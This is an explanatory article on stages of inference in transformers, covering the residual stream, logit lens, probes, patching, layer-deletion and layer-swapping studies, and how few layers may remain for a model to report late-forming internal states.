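# Stages of Inference in Transformers and the Layers Left for Self-Report

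## How a state inside a transformer can reach its words

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It runs a text through a fixed sequence of layers and gives a probability to every word that might come next. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted and swapped layers in several such models and proposed that inference happens in four stages, from joining word fragments in the first layers to sharpening the final prediction in the last.

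The order of the layers also matters for self-report, a model's ability to describe its own internal states. Users ask chatbots how sure they are of an answer, and safety researchers would like to ask models whether they have detected that they are being tested. An answer can reflect an internal state only if that state affects the words the model writes. Some states form in late layers, leaving few layers in which they could affect those words. Whether this limits self-report in practice depends on details of how transformers work.

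### From text to the next word

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2). The layers then change the vector at each position in the text step by step.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. At each token, several attention heads work in parallel, each combining information from that token and earlier ones in proportions that depend on the contents of their vectors. Attention never uses later tokens, because they don't exist yet when the model is generating text. The MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

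Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there. If h(l) is the vector at some token after layer l, and f is everything the next layer computes, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

where f also takes in, through attention, the h(l) vectors of earlier tokens. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

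After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a word-scoring matrix (the unembedding matrix) to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again for the next token. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and most of the open-weight models in the experiments below have between 28 and 64.

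### Reading and changing a vector partway up

Since every layer adds to the same stream, one can apply the word-scoring matrix to a vector from the middle of the stack, skipping the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the stack the model's final choice was usually among the leading candidates. On the words "model with 175", for instance, the lens first showed "million" and then settled on a comma (the real text had "billion").

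The same post shows that the lens can miss information in the model. In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the last few layers. The model must have kept some trace of it in earlier layers, in a form that the word-scoring matrix could not decode.

A probe can find information in such forms. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the model's vectors to predict a property, such as whether "bank" in a sentence means a riverside or a financial institution. The usual linear version multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest score. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) named the method and applied it layer by layer without changing the network.

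Activation patching tests what a vector causes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations (the numbers inside a running network) with saved ones from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three passes. The first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and yields "Paris", and the second runs on "The Colosseum is in" and yields "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum run, but with the vector at one layer and one token copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves toward "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two answers. If the output doesn't change, the information was somewhere else.

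Research on self-report relies heavily on a related intervention, concept injection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, computed a vector for a concept by subtracting the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt that contained the concept. Adding that vector to the residual stream in another conversation creates an internal state whose content the experimenter knows. The experimenter can then ask the model whether it notices anything.

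### The reach rule

Layer l+1 takes as input the vectors that layer l outputs, and attention carries information from a token only to itself or to later tokens. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write this channel as an arrow from the vector at position i after layer l to the vector at position j after layer l+1, where i ≤ j. So a state at token t after layer l can affect only layers above l, at token t or later tokens. The same restriction appears in the mathematics of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, where a small change at layer l and token t shifts the final vectors only at token t and later tokens.

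The rule also limits how much processing a state can still receive. Every move raises the layer number by one, whether the information stays at its token or crosses to a later one. In a model with L layers, a path from a state at layer l to an output therefore contains at most L − l layers, which is the state's remaining depth. Crossing more tokens does not increase this depth, because even a thousand tokens later, the lowest layer that can read the state is still layer l+1.

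A toy model with ten layers processes a story in which Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. At the token "bank", layer 4 adds a vector that represents the riverside meaning. Layers 5 to 10 can use this vector at "bank" and at every later token. If the riverside meaning matters for a word the model must produce three tokens later, the information could get there by 56 routes, each passing through six layers. This count distinguishes routes only by which token the information is at after each layer.

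Now suppose that the riverside vector forms only at layer 9. Layer 10 can still fetch it through attention at any later token, and layer 10's MLP can transform the result once before it reaches the word-scoring matrix. Layers 1 to 9 at the later tokens cannot access the vector, so they would have to compute the meaning of "bank" again from the story.

| Riverside state present after | Layers that can still use it, at "bank" or later | Remaining depth |
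|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 5 to 10 | 6 |
| Layer 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Layer 10 | none | 0 |

The last row is peculiar. There is no layer 11 to take in what layer 10 has added, at this token or at any other, so the only thing that ever acts on it is the word-scoring matrix. Say that layer 10 cuts the probability of "river" from 60 percent to 20 percent, and the software draws "water". The next pass receives the token "water" at the bottom of the stack. It does not receive either percentage, or any sign that "river" was ahead until the last moment. Later passes can know the processing in the last layer only from the word it produced. (Layer 10 at a later token does have access to the vector that went into layer 10 at the earlier one, so the model could repeat some of the work, but that would be a fresh computation and not a record of the old one.)

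The sampled token is therefore the only way for information in later layers to return to earlier ones. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that with a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can carry at most about 17 bits. But once the model has written "the riverside", that information enters at the first layer, and all ten layers can process it. Written step-by-step reasoning makes use of this, but only if the state first influences a word.

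Real models have the same limit. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) discusses the fishing story with evidence from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. In the model's lower layers, the vector at "bank" mixed both meanings, and the riverside meaning became dominant only in higher layers. When the answer to a later question began to form before those layers, the model could use the financial meaning and predict a cash machine. Mozer and colleagues add that the problem grows when a state must be updated repeatedly, because each update that depends on the previous one has to happen in a higher layer, until no layers are left.

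Tirosh and colleagues also measured how much the missing downward path hurts performance. They trained two-layer transformers to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. An ordinary transformer performed at chance on sequences of twelve or more shuffles, even with eight times the training. When they added a channel that fed the model's output probabilities back in at the bottom, the two-layer model got every twelve-shuffle sequence right.

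### Decodable and reportable states

A state is decodable if an outside classifier, such as a probe, can read it from the activations. It is reportable if the model's words can depend on it when someone asks. A state can easily be decodable without being reportable, because a researcher trains the probe using the correct answers, and the model's later layers may not have learned to extract the same information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a vector can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Philosophers similarly distinguish between information that is merely present and information that later layers can exploit, in the terms of *Representation in large language models* (2025).

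Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, measured the gap between what a probe can read and what a model's own layers can use. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model with 28 layers, short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. At each layer they checked whether a linear probe could read the correct digit from the vector at the last token. They then patched that vector into a run on a prompt that contained the question but not the program, and checked whether the remaining layers produced the correct digit. They subtracted any preference for certain digits that this prompt produced by itself. On average, the model's own layers first succeeded 10.7 layers after the probe did, or about 38 percent of the stack. Across sixteen models, the delay ranged from 24 to 42 percent. For some programs, the probe succeeded at some layer but the model's own layers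 never did.

The exact size of this delay is uncertain, because the patched run cuts the remaining layers off from the program, and in normal operation they could have retrieved more information from it. Computing an answer also differs from reporting on one's own state. But if a probe can read an answer for a third of the stack before the model can use it, a state that a probe detects in early layers may not be usable by the model until late ones.

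A model can carry a clear signal about its own earlier state that barely affects its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts such as "fear" or "bread" into layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent, against 0.2 percent without an injection. Yet the logit lens showed a clear "yes" signal around layers 58 to 62, which shrank in the last two or three layers. When the prompt also included a text on how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent after an injection and only to 0.8 percent without one. The injected layers were the same with both prompts, so whether the model reports a state depends on the prompt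 as well as on depth.

Not every true statement that a model makes about itself is a report in the relevant sense. Lindsey calls a model's description of its internal state introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy.* The description must be true of the state.
- *Grounding.* The description must causally depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
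- *Internality.* The influence must run inside the model, and not through words that the model has already written and could draw conclusions from.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model must internally register that it is in the state before or while describing it, and not merely convert the state into a word.

A model that calls itself a transformer because its training data included that fact is accurate, but its statement is not grounded. To illustrate the fourth criterion, Lindsey describes a model whose neurons an experimenter stimulates so that it tends to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The sentence is correct, but nothing in the model registered the state before it produced the word. Experimenters therefore tend to ask whether the model notices an unusual thought,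 because a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Such questions give only indirect evidence, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that models meet this criterion.

Two of the criteria affect how many layers are left for self-report. Internality rules out the sampled word, the only route that is not limited by the reach rule. The internal registration of a state also has to come after the state itself, so it uses some of the remaining layers before the model begins to choose an answer.

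### The layer-budget argument

The idea that depth is a scarce resource is almost as old as the logit lens. A transformer has to turn the current token into a prediction of the next one by the top of the stack, and *interpreting GPT* drew the conclusion that "GPT has a deadline". Applied to self-report in a single pass, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every internal state forms at some depth, and some states form late.
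2. A report on a state needs further steps after the state has formed, such as registering it, bringing it to the token where the answer begins and selecting a word.
3. Steps that build on one another need successive layers, all of them above the layer where the state formed.
4. For some states, fewer layers remain than these steps need.

If all four hold, there are states that a model cannot report in that pass, however easily a probe can read them.

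The third premise follows from the reach rule, so it is close to an architectural fact, although one layer can fit in two short steps because attention comes before the MLP in most models. A state must also have some depth by construction. The layer at which a given state forms and the number of steps a report takes are empirical questions, because the architecture doesn't determine them and training can compress several steps into one. Mozer and colleagues cite models that learned such shortcuts for tracking a changing situation. The fourth premise combines these unknowns and could be true of one state and false of another in the same model.

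Some evidence supports the second premise. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens and had three open-weight models name the token or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, so that no model could draw on its own earlier words. A small group of attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. The report therefore took at least two steps, the second in a later layer than the first, but the steps were close together. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the first group of heads was in layers 13 to 16 and the second was a single head in layer 17.

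On the fourth premise, running out of layers has been shown to cause failures in ordinary question answering. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that require two facts in sequence. When a model retrieved the first fact in too late a layer to look up the second, feeding the vector from that layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66 percent of the failures. This intervention is the right kind of test because it supplies the missing layers and changes little else.

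The evidence on self-report is less clear. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected a concept into one of ten sentences in Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model which sentence it was. When they injected at layer 2, the model was right up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they injected at layer 11 or later, it did no better than guessing. In a five-sentence version with injection at layer 2, the accuracy of the answer read out by the logit lens rose gradually, from 28 percent at layer 4 to 60 percent at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20. Hahami and colleagues infer that a late injection leaves too few layers for this build-up. They also found that later layers shrink the injected disturbance, which would make late injections harder to report for a different reason.

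A shortage of layers can explain the failure at layer 20, which has eleven layers above it, but not the failure at layer 11, which has twenty. That is more than the sixteen layers over which the answer took shape after an early injection. One reason for the failure at layer 11 may be that the experimenters used the same range of absolute strengths at every layer. The residual stream typically grows in magnitude toward the top, so a given vector disturbs it less at later layers. Another likely reason is that the attention heads best at locating the injected sentence were in layers 3 to 8, so an injection at layer 11 comes after them.

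If a shortage of layers were the only obstacle to self-report, adding depth should help. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) tested this with Ouro, a model that runs its stack several times before it produces a word. Concepts injected in an early loop had the most processing ahead of them, but the model named injected concepts more accurately only when the injection came in the final loop. This is one model, and the earlier signals may have faded on the way. Still, layers are not interchangeable, because each has its own weights and can perform only the operations it learned in training. Twenty layers above a state don't help the model report it if the attention heads that would have picked it up are below it.

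## What deleting and swapping layers does to a model

Running a model without one of its layers gives a first idea of what the layer contributes. The residual stream makes this easy, because the experimenter can set the layer's contribution to zero and the next layer then receives the vector h unchanged. This is called zero ablation, or layer deletion when applied to a whole layer. A milder test keeps every layer but swaps two adjacent ones. Neither test changes any weights, so the other layers can't adapt.

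Lad and colleagues deleted every layer in turn and swapped every adjacent pair. The revised version of their study covers sixteen open-weight models from five families:

| Family | Layers, by model size |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 (124M parameters), 24 (355M), 36 (774M), 48 (1.5B) |
| Pythia | 24 (410M and 1.4B), 32 (2.8B and 6.9B) |
| Phi | 24 (Phi-1 and Phi-1.5), 32 (Phi-2) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 24 (0.5B), 28 (1.5B), 36 (3B) |
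| Llama 3.2 | 16 (1B), 28 (3B) |

They ran the altered models on one million tokens from random passages of the Pile, a public text collection. The Pile is Pythia's training set and overlaps with GPT-2's, so unfamiliar text should not add to the damage in these two model families. Each swap has a matching deletion. In a five-layer model, swapping layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1-2-4-3-5, and the matching deletion gives 1-2-4-5, so the two runs differ only in whether layer 3 runs late or not at all.

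The main measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token. If P(w) is the original model's probability for token w and Q(w) is the altered model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" 90 percent and "London" 10 percent, and the altered model gives them 60 and 40. The divergence is then about 0.23 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), although "Paris" is still the most likely word. Lad and colleagues therefore also recorded top-1 agreement, the share of tokens for which both models have the same most likely word. A further measure, entropy, is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads it over many. Finally, they scored the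 altered models on three benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

### Fragile ends and a tolerant middle

Most interventions did little harm. The altered models kept between 72 and 95 percent of their original top-1 accuracy, and models with more layers tended to hold up better. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting it or swapping it with the second ruined the predictions. Entropy rose sharply, so the models were spreading their probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is more an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors than an ordinary layer.

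Swapping the last two layers caused a similar collapse in Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions unchanged. Lad and colleagues suspect two reasons for GPT-2's greater resilience. Its developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and probably encourages redundancy. Its layers also have fewer parameters each, so deleting one removes less. They did not test either explanation separately.

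Swaps did even less harm than deletions in the middle layers. If layers a and b run in their normal order, the stream h becomes h + a(h) + b(h + a(h)). In reverse order, it becomes h + b(h) + a(h + b(h)). The two results are close when neither layer's output depends much on what the other has just added. Such neighbours work largely in parallel, so a stack of 32 layers may perform far fewer than 32 steps in sequence. The benchmark scores followed the same pattern, with severe losses at the first and last layers and small losses in between.

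From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues derived their four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Signs in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletion and swapping are catastrophic; attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meanings and task information from context | Probes read more and patching has larger effects, but the logit lens shows little progress toward the next word; attention does much of the work |
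| Prediction ensembling | Turns these features into likely next words through many components at once | The logit lens starts to approach the final prediction; MLPs contribute more; neurons that raise the scores of particular words appear |
| Residual sharpening | Suppresses what does not serve the next word | Neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them |

The researchers caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that two stages can take place in the same layer. The pattern is also an aggregate over many tokens, and an individual token, such as one that requires recalling a fact, may not follow it. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the NeurIPS 2025 version, renames the last stage "residual calibration" and presents the whole scheme as a hypothesis.

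### Why residual networks survive the surgery

Lad and colleagues' main explanation for the resilience comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out what a network of three residual layers computes from an input y0:

y3 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)) + f3(y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)))

At each layer, information can go through f or around it along the residual connection. Three layers therefore give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes from input to output, and n layers give 2^n. Deleting a layer leaves half of the routes open. A network without residual connections has only one route, so deleting any layer breaks it.

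Their experiments support this. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer network without residual connections reduced its accuracy on small images from ten classes to chance. Most single deletions barely affected a residual network with 54 blocks (110 layers), and the exceptions were blocks that reduce the resolution of the image. Deleting ten blocks left only about one in a thousand of the paths through the network, yet the error rate was around 20 percent, compared with 90 percent for guessing. Shuffling blocks also raised the error gradually. The residual network behaves much like a committee whose votes get only slightly worse each time a member leaves.

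More than 95 percent of the routes pass through only 19 to 35 of the network's 54 blocks, and the training signal came mainly through the shorter routes. Later research reviewed in *On residual network depth* (2025) found that a much wider and shallower residual network could outperform a very deep and thin one. If transformers are similar, much of their ordinary work needs far fewer sequential steps than they have layers, and a state that forms late would have too few layers left only for work that needs more steps.

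The comparison with voters is loose, though. In the equation above, f3 receives a single sum, and because f3 is not linear, its output doesn't split into separate contributions from each route. Veit and colleagues claim only that the routes do not depend strongly on one another.

Transformers also have a more active form of resilience, called self-repair. After an experimenter removes a component, some later components change their output, which partly makes up for the loss. Lad and colleagues cite this as support for the ensemble explanation because it shows that parallel paths exist. Self-repair also makes deletion results harder to interpret, since a layer can do important work in the intact model and still look dispensable if later layers compensate for its removal.

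### Removing many layers at once

Engineers have a practical interest in deleting layers because a model with fewer layers is cheaper to run. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven models with 32 to 80 layers. They chose the block with the smallest angle between the vector entering it and the vector leaving it. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training.

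On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy stayed nearly flat as larger blocks of layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after the removal of 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models. In the healed models, however, the error in next-token prediction grew steadily with every layer removed, so the models were being damaged even while their MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat.

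Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last one. The models soon fell to near chance without healing, but with it they did about as well as models pruned by the more careful method. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the extra training repairs the mismatch at the cut and does not teach the model anything new. If so, part of the damage from an unhealed deletion comes from feeding a layer unfamiliar input, not from losing what the deleted layer computed.

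*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removes layers without any retraining. Its Block Influence score is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, so a layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores near zero. The paper reports that removing the ten lowest-scoring of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers lowered its MMLU score only from 55.0 to 52.2 (54.7 in the main results table). Removing layers hurt writing more, at least in smaller models. When about a quarter of Llama 2 7B was removed, its score on XSum, a summarization test, fell from 19.4 to 0.7, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points. The 13B model's XSum score fell from 23.5 to 17.6.

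Men and colleagues also tested the parts of Llama 2 7B's last layer separately. They measured perplexity, a next-token error score that is lower for better models. Deleting the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its MLP raised it to 12.35, but deleting only its attention raised it to just 7.65. They suggest that the last MLP works as part of the word-scoring step, which would explain why the last layer matters so much more than the layers just below it.

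*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) points out that removing one layer changes the input of every layer after it, so the damage from removing two sets of layers together generally differs from the sum of the damage from removing each alone. One therefore can't plan a large cut by adding up the effects of small ones. A model that still works after losing any one middle layer may not work after losing five.

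### Order matters more for arithmetic

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried a wider range of operations on frozen models, mainly Llama 2 7B with its 32 layers and the older model BERT-Large with 24. They left the first and last few layers in place and did one of the following to the middle ones:

- skipped them
- ran them in reverse order
- ran them in random order
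- ran them all in parallel on the same input and averaged the results
- replaced each of them with a copy of the centre layer

Performance declined gradually in every case except the copies, where it soon fell to chance. Reversing the layers did less damage than skipping them, and putting them in random order did less still. Sun and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that a random order keeps some pairs of layers in their trained sequence. They conclude from the failure of the copies that the middle layers do different things, even though they can work on each other's output.

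The damage depended heavily on the type of task. Running the layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every Llama benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where scores fell much more steeply. On a problem about the total cost of three sets of clothes, the altered model set up the same sums as the original but got them wrong, giving 3 × 42 as 142. Abstract reasoning questions were also more sensitive than tests of common sense. Sun and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that some reasoning depends on the order of steps within a single pass.

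A further experiment, which fed the averaged output of the parallel layers back into the same layers several times, supports that reading. Three rounds worked much better than one, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. Running layers in parallel removes the sequence between them, and each extra round restores some of it.

Gromov and colleagues found a similar split. In Llama 2 70B, GSM8K scores began to fall as soon as they removed layers. HellaSwag scores did too, which fits less well, because Sun and colleagues count HellaSwag among the tasks that depend little on layer order. To test whether long answers caused the GSM8K drop, Gromov and colleagues also had the pruned models reason in writing before answering MMLU questions. MMLU scores still stayed flat over the first layers removed, as they had without written reasoning.

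Removing layers can cause damage that shows up only when a model writes a longer answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and compared ways of scoring them on MMLU. When it scored only the likelihood of the answer options, removing the earliest layers did most of the damage. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in score.

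In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) report the most useful test for single-pass processing. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Summaries mostly stayed intact, but removing certain layers sharply lowered performance in mathematics and programming. The depth of those layers varied with the model and the task. They then gave the models 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially lowered its accuracy even on this test, where errors in the model's own earlier output could not affect the score.

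Retraining did not fully undo such losses. Shrestha and colleagues trained a more heavily pruned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K solutions written by the intact model. Its score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, still well below the original 79.3. So models tolerate changes to their middle layers when predicting the average next word and answering many exam questions, but much less on tasks where one result feeds into the next. Self-report may well be one of those tasks if it also takes several steps.

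### Newer models and mixtures of experts

The sixteen models in the original experiments are small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Many current models also use a different design, called a mixture of experts. Each layer has many smaller networks (the experts) instead of a single MLP, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Researchers can therefore remove part of a layer while the rest keeps working.

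In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) blocked experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts each, of which 8 process any given token. They blocked the 40 percent of experts with the smallest weights in one region of the stack and had the model translate 100 pieces of program code. The output stayed the same or similar in 64 cases when the blocked experts were in the first ten layers, 67 when they were in the middle twenty and 80 when they were in the last ten. Because the middle region has twice as many layers as the first, blocking experts there did less damage per layer.

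This agrees with the older results, but the last layer was not especially vulnerable. In a test with 300 prompts, blocking 45 percent of the experts in all of the last ten layers preserved 245 outputs, and leaving the final layer intact preserved 247. This may be because Sharma and colleagues blocked the experts with the smallest weights, and the router could send each token to others in the same layer.

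*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports the opposite intervention, removing the experts to which the router gave the most weight, on OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers. Removing the top three from the last layer raised the average prediction error by 0.214 nats, while removing them from any of the five other layers tested raised it by at most 0.061. The increase for the first layer was among the smallest, at 0.016. This is compatible with the severe damage Lad and colleagues found when they deleted the first layer, because here the layer's attention and remaining experts were still running.

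Deleting whole layers from a newer model gives less orderly results. *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization* (2026) covers Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which has 52 layers, each an attention layer, an expert layer or a layer of Mamba, an alternative to attention. The model scored 86.3 on one benchmark without expert layers 8 and 45, but 44.7 without 8 and 10. Removing attention layers 5 and 42 left a score of 80.7, and removing 5 and 33 left zero. The effect of deleting a layer is therefore hard to predict from its position without knowing which other layer is missing. Each of these layers is only one part of an ordinary transformer layer, so deleting one is not equivalent to deleting a layer from GPT-2 or Pythia.

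The newer studies thus support the finding that early layers are fragile and many later ones are tolerant, though there are large exceptions for particular layers and tasks. None of the three mixture-of-experts studies repeats the full set of single deletions and adjacent swaps, so it is still unclear whether the four stages apply to such models.

### From damage curves to stages

The damage curve has three visible regions: a fragile start, a tolerant middle and, in many models, a fragile end. Sun and colleagues also found three groups of layers when they compared the vectors at different depths. The proposed boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling is inside the tolerant middle, and deletion alone gives little evidence of it.

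A stack without distinct stages could produce much the same curve. Gromov and colleagues assume that, after the first few layers, each layer changes the stream only slightly. Deleting one then gives the next layer a slightly wrong input, and the error spreads through all the layers above. Errors from earlier deletions pass through more layers, so damage should fall smoothly with the depth of the deleted layer. The first and last layers would still be exceptions, because the first works on raw token vectors and the last feeds the word-scoring matrix directly.

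The case for a midpoint boundary therefore rests on other evidence, such as the logit lens and the counts of neurons that raise or lower word scores. Lad and colleagues also found evidence in the swaps. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, they compared what a swapped layer added to the stream with what it and its neighbours normally add. In the first half of the stack, an MLP that ran one place early produced output resembling that of the layer it had replaced. In the second half, an MLP moved the same way produced output that kept its usual direction and had almost nothing in common with its neighbours'. This suggests a shift from overlapping to specialized work, which would not be expected if the layers changed only smoothly with depth. However, the evidence comes from two models, and it does not establish that the layers shift from building features to predicting words.

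Similar vectors are also a poor guide to what layers do. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes exchanging two layers, which tests whether their order matters, from overwriting one with a copy of the other, which tests whether they do the same job. In every model and pair tested, the exchange did no more damage than the copying, and in Pythia the gap widened during training. In Qwen3 8B, removing a layer chosen by a method based on similar representations raised perplexity by 9.6 percent, while removing one chosen by the exchange test raised it by only 2.5 percent. Layers that tolerate an exchange may therefore do quite different jobs, as may layers across which the vectors change smoothly.

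Zero ablation can overstate a layer's importance. Suppose a layer adds nearly the same vector to the stream for every text. Setting its output to zero removes that constant, and the later layers may fail because they always had it in training. The layer then appears to do essential processing even though it carries almost no information about the text. Replacing its output with its average over many texts (mean ablation) would leave the constant in place. Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation to keep the deletions comparable with the swaps, so their curves reflect both the loss of information and the effect of unfamiliar input on later layers.

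Averaging over tokens can also hide a layer's importance. In the OLMoE experiment, removing seven of the active experts raised the median error by less than 0.02 nats at every layer tested. But in the last layer, the error rose by at least 2.6 nats for the worst-affected 5 percent of tokens. Averaging could also hide a layer's importance for self-report, which hardly ever comes up in a million tokens of ordinary text. Even if the attention heads that Zou and colleagues found in layers 13 to 16 of Llama 3.1 8B are essential for reporting an injected concept, deleting one of those layers might barely change the average error in next-word prediction.

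## Early layers: joining tokens and building features

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", which mean little alone. The model has to build a vector for the whole word before later layers can work with its meaning. This step, called detokenization, is the first of the four proposed stages. It happens in the layers that did some of the worst damage when deleted.

### How fragments become a word

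Attention carries information only forward, so the last fragment of a word is the first place where all the fragments can come together. The process has three steps:

1. Attention at the last fragment concentrates on the tokens just before it.
2. Certain attention heads copy information from the earlier fragments to the last one.
3. MLPs combine this information with the vector of the last fragment, which then resembles the vector of a whole word.

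Lad and colleagues found evidence for the first two steps. Attention heads in early layers attended much more to nearby tokens than to distant ones, and this difference shrank with depth. The researchers also compared 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences that did not. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moved information to the word's last token, which attended most strongly to the word's first token. This pattern did not appear in the other sequences. Such heads, called subjoiner heads, were more common in the first half of the models.

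Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that some of this is visible in a model's weights, without running it on any text. They studied the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. There, the vector at each position is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score that decides how much position i attends to an earlier position j is

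s(i, j) = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ

where W is a matrix and b a vector, both fixed by the weights of the attention head. Multiplying this out gives six terms. The term e_i W e_jᵀ measures how strongly one token attends to another regardless of where they are. For "iens" in head 7, it was highest for "sap" and second highest for "Al" (as in "Aliens"), out of the whole vocabulary. For "Jackson", the top three were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

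Kamoda and colleagues also tested how well this term picks out pairs of tokens that often occur together in web text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, while head 1, which mostly attends to copies of the same token, scored 0.40. The two terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens, so head 7 attends most to tokens that are both close and likely to belong to the same word. This explains where attention goes in one layer, but not what the MLPs do with the result or how the model avoids joining neighbouring words that should stay separate.

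### Patching a split word

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested how well Llama 2 7B rebuilds a word from its pieces. They gave the model English words that it has as single tokens, such as "poor", both whole and artificially split, as in "po" and "or". If the model joins the pieces successfully, the vector at "or" should end up close to the vector for "poor". They compared the vectors near the top of the stack using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The split "po|or" scored 0.91 against "poor", but "err|or" scored only 0.48 against "error".

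A low score affects what the model predicts next. Llama 2 7B predicted much the same words after "ad|vanced" as after the normal token, such as "technology". After "advance|d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", which would complete the stray "d" as "draft" or "diet".

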